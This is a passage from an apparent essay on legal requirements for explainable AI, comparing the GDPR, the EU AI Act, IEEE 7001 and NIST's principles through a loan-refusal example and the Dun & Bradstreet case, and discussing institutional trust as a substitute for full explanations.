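These provisions describe results, such as a deployer being able to interpret an output, but not how to achieve them. Hummel and colleagues observe that the Act lacks concrete technical requirements for explanations, and that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are to work out the details. Until they do, companies can follow existing standards and guidance, but doing so does not prove that they comply with the law.

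IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets transparency levels separately for each stakeholder group. In the draft Héder describes, the groups are users, the general public or bystanders, and experts, who include certification agencies and auditors, accident investigators, and advisers in court cases. Héder considers mathematical XAI methods suitable for the experts, while users may need only a plain sentence, for example that other listeners who liked a song also liked the next one. Agencies need more administrative information to hold someone accountable.

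Under this classification, our applicant's group depends on who enters the application. Someone who applies through the bank's website is a user, but someone whose application an officer types in is an affected member of the public. Both may want to contest a refusal. If the bank chose less transparency for the public than for users, the second applicant could receive less information merely because an officer typed in the application.

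The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles of explainable AI in 2021. Under the first, a system should give reasons for its outputs. Under the second, the intended audience should be able to understand those reasons. Under the third, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system arrived at its output. Under the fourth, the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

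NIST lists understanding and accuracy separately, so the false letter about £45,000 would meet the first principle and violate the second. Under the last principle, the lender should not let its network decide about incomes above £60,000 if the network was designed only for lower ones. Most definitions of explainability do not cover this, because they concern how to explain an output and not whether the system should have produced one.

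| Source | Audience | Aspect | Representation | Test of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person subject to an automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Concise and in plain language, not just a complex formula | The person can understand the decision and contest it |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | Outputs, accuracy and limitations | Instructions for use | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately |
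| AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee the system | Its abilities, limitations and outputs | Open, but with suitable interface tools | They can interpret the output correctly and override it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful", otherwise open | Open |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Authorities and certification bodies | Whether the system meets the legal requirements | Technical documentation | They can assess compliance |
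| IEEE 7001 | Users, the public, several kinds of experts | Depends on the group | Depends on the group | The level reached for each group |
| NIST's principles | Whoever the explanation is intended for | Outputs and how the system produces them | Open | The audience understands, and the explanation is accurate |

Each of these sources names an audience, except NIST, which leaves the choice to the developer. They are much less specific about how to test whether that audience has understood. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets the share of refused applicants who must be able to use a letter. A cautious lender could test its letters on refused applicants, as in the prediction tasks described earlier, and keep the results as evidence. An individual could still object that they had not understood their own letter, because the GDPR gives the right to each person rather than to a typical member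 of a group.

### Whether the law should say what explanations are for

Buchholz, who judges explanation methods by whether they serve a person's goals, criticizes regulation for not stating what the required explanations are for. A lender therefore cannot tell whether a letter explaining a refusal has to help the applicant contest the decision, apply again, or both.

Defenders of general wording usually reply that it lets courts and regulators adapt the law to new technology and different cases. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling supports this reply. Article 15(1)(h) does not mention a purpose, but the Court of Justice inferred from the rest of the GDPR that its main purpose for automated decisions is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. This allowed the Court to reject complex formulas as explanations and suggest counterfactuals, although the GDPR mentions neither.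 If legislators had required companies in 2016 to disclose their formulas, many people would now be entitled to information they could not use.

This flexibility, however, can cause delay and uncertainty. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not interpret the article until February 2025, and even then it left the Viennese court to decide exactly what the agency had to send. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a contract for €10 a month. In the meantime, other companies had to guess what the law required.

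Buchholz's complaint is therefore less convincing for the GDPR than it was before the ruling, and it hardly applies to Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires that deployers be able to interpret outputs and use them appropriately. It is strongest for Article 86, which gives no purpose for explanations. The Act's preamble says only that they should help people exercise their rights. Legislators could fix this by writing that affected people must be able to recognise errors and contest the decision. Companies would then know what to test, and courts could still adapt the form of explanations because the law would not prescribe a formula or a chart.

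### Relying on institutions instead of full explanations

*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) proposes that if an AI system is too complex for anyone to explain fully, people should base their trust in it on accountable institutions. The paper compares this to vaccines, which people can accept without understanding the biochemistry if they trust the public health system.

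The framework has three stages. The first is to reduce accidental opacity, which has avoidable causes such as secrecy, poor documentation or unclear language. The second is to limit the effects of the opacity that remains because people cannot follow the model's calculations. The third is to delegate trust to institutions, through audits, ethics boards, certification and ways to appeal. Those responsible repeat the process as the technology and people's expectations change.

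A lender with a neural network could first tell applicants which data it uses and how to appeal. It could then let the network decide only on applicants with incomes below £60,000, where it has tested the network well, and have officers decide on the rest. Finally, it could let an independent auditor examine the decisions. Herrera and Calderón give similar examples, including a hospital that uses an opaque model to find abnormalities in chest X-rays. The hospital restricts what the model may do on its own, documents every diagnosis, gives patients a simple explanation and lets them ask for a human expert. These examples illustrate a theoretical framework and are not evidence that such measures would lead people to trust the right systems.

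EU law already delegates in this way for trade secrets, where a court or authority may examine information that the applicant never sees. But under the GDPR, oversight cannot replace the explanation owed to the applicant, because a company must give one even when the system is complex. Herrera and Calderón's proposal is compatible with this if the institutions check what the applicant cannot and the applicant still learns enough to contest the decision.

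The institutions also need explanations. An auditor who cannot interpret the lender's network may overlook a fault that affects only a few people. Institutions also make mistakes. After the Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet's information insufficient, the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment refused to enforce it. The authority considered the company's duty fulfilled, although the company had sent CK nothing more. CK could challenge the authority in court because the right to an explanation was hers.
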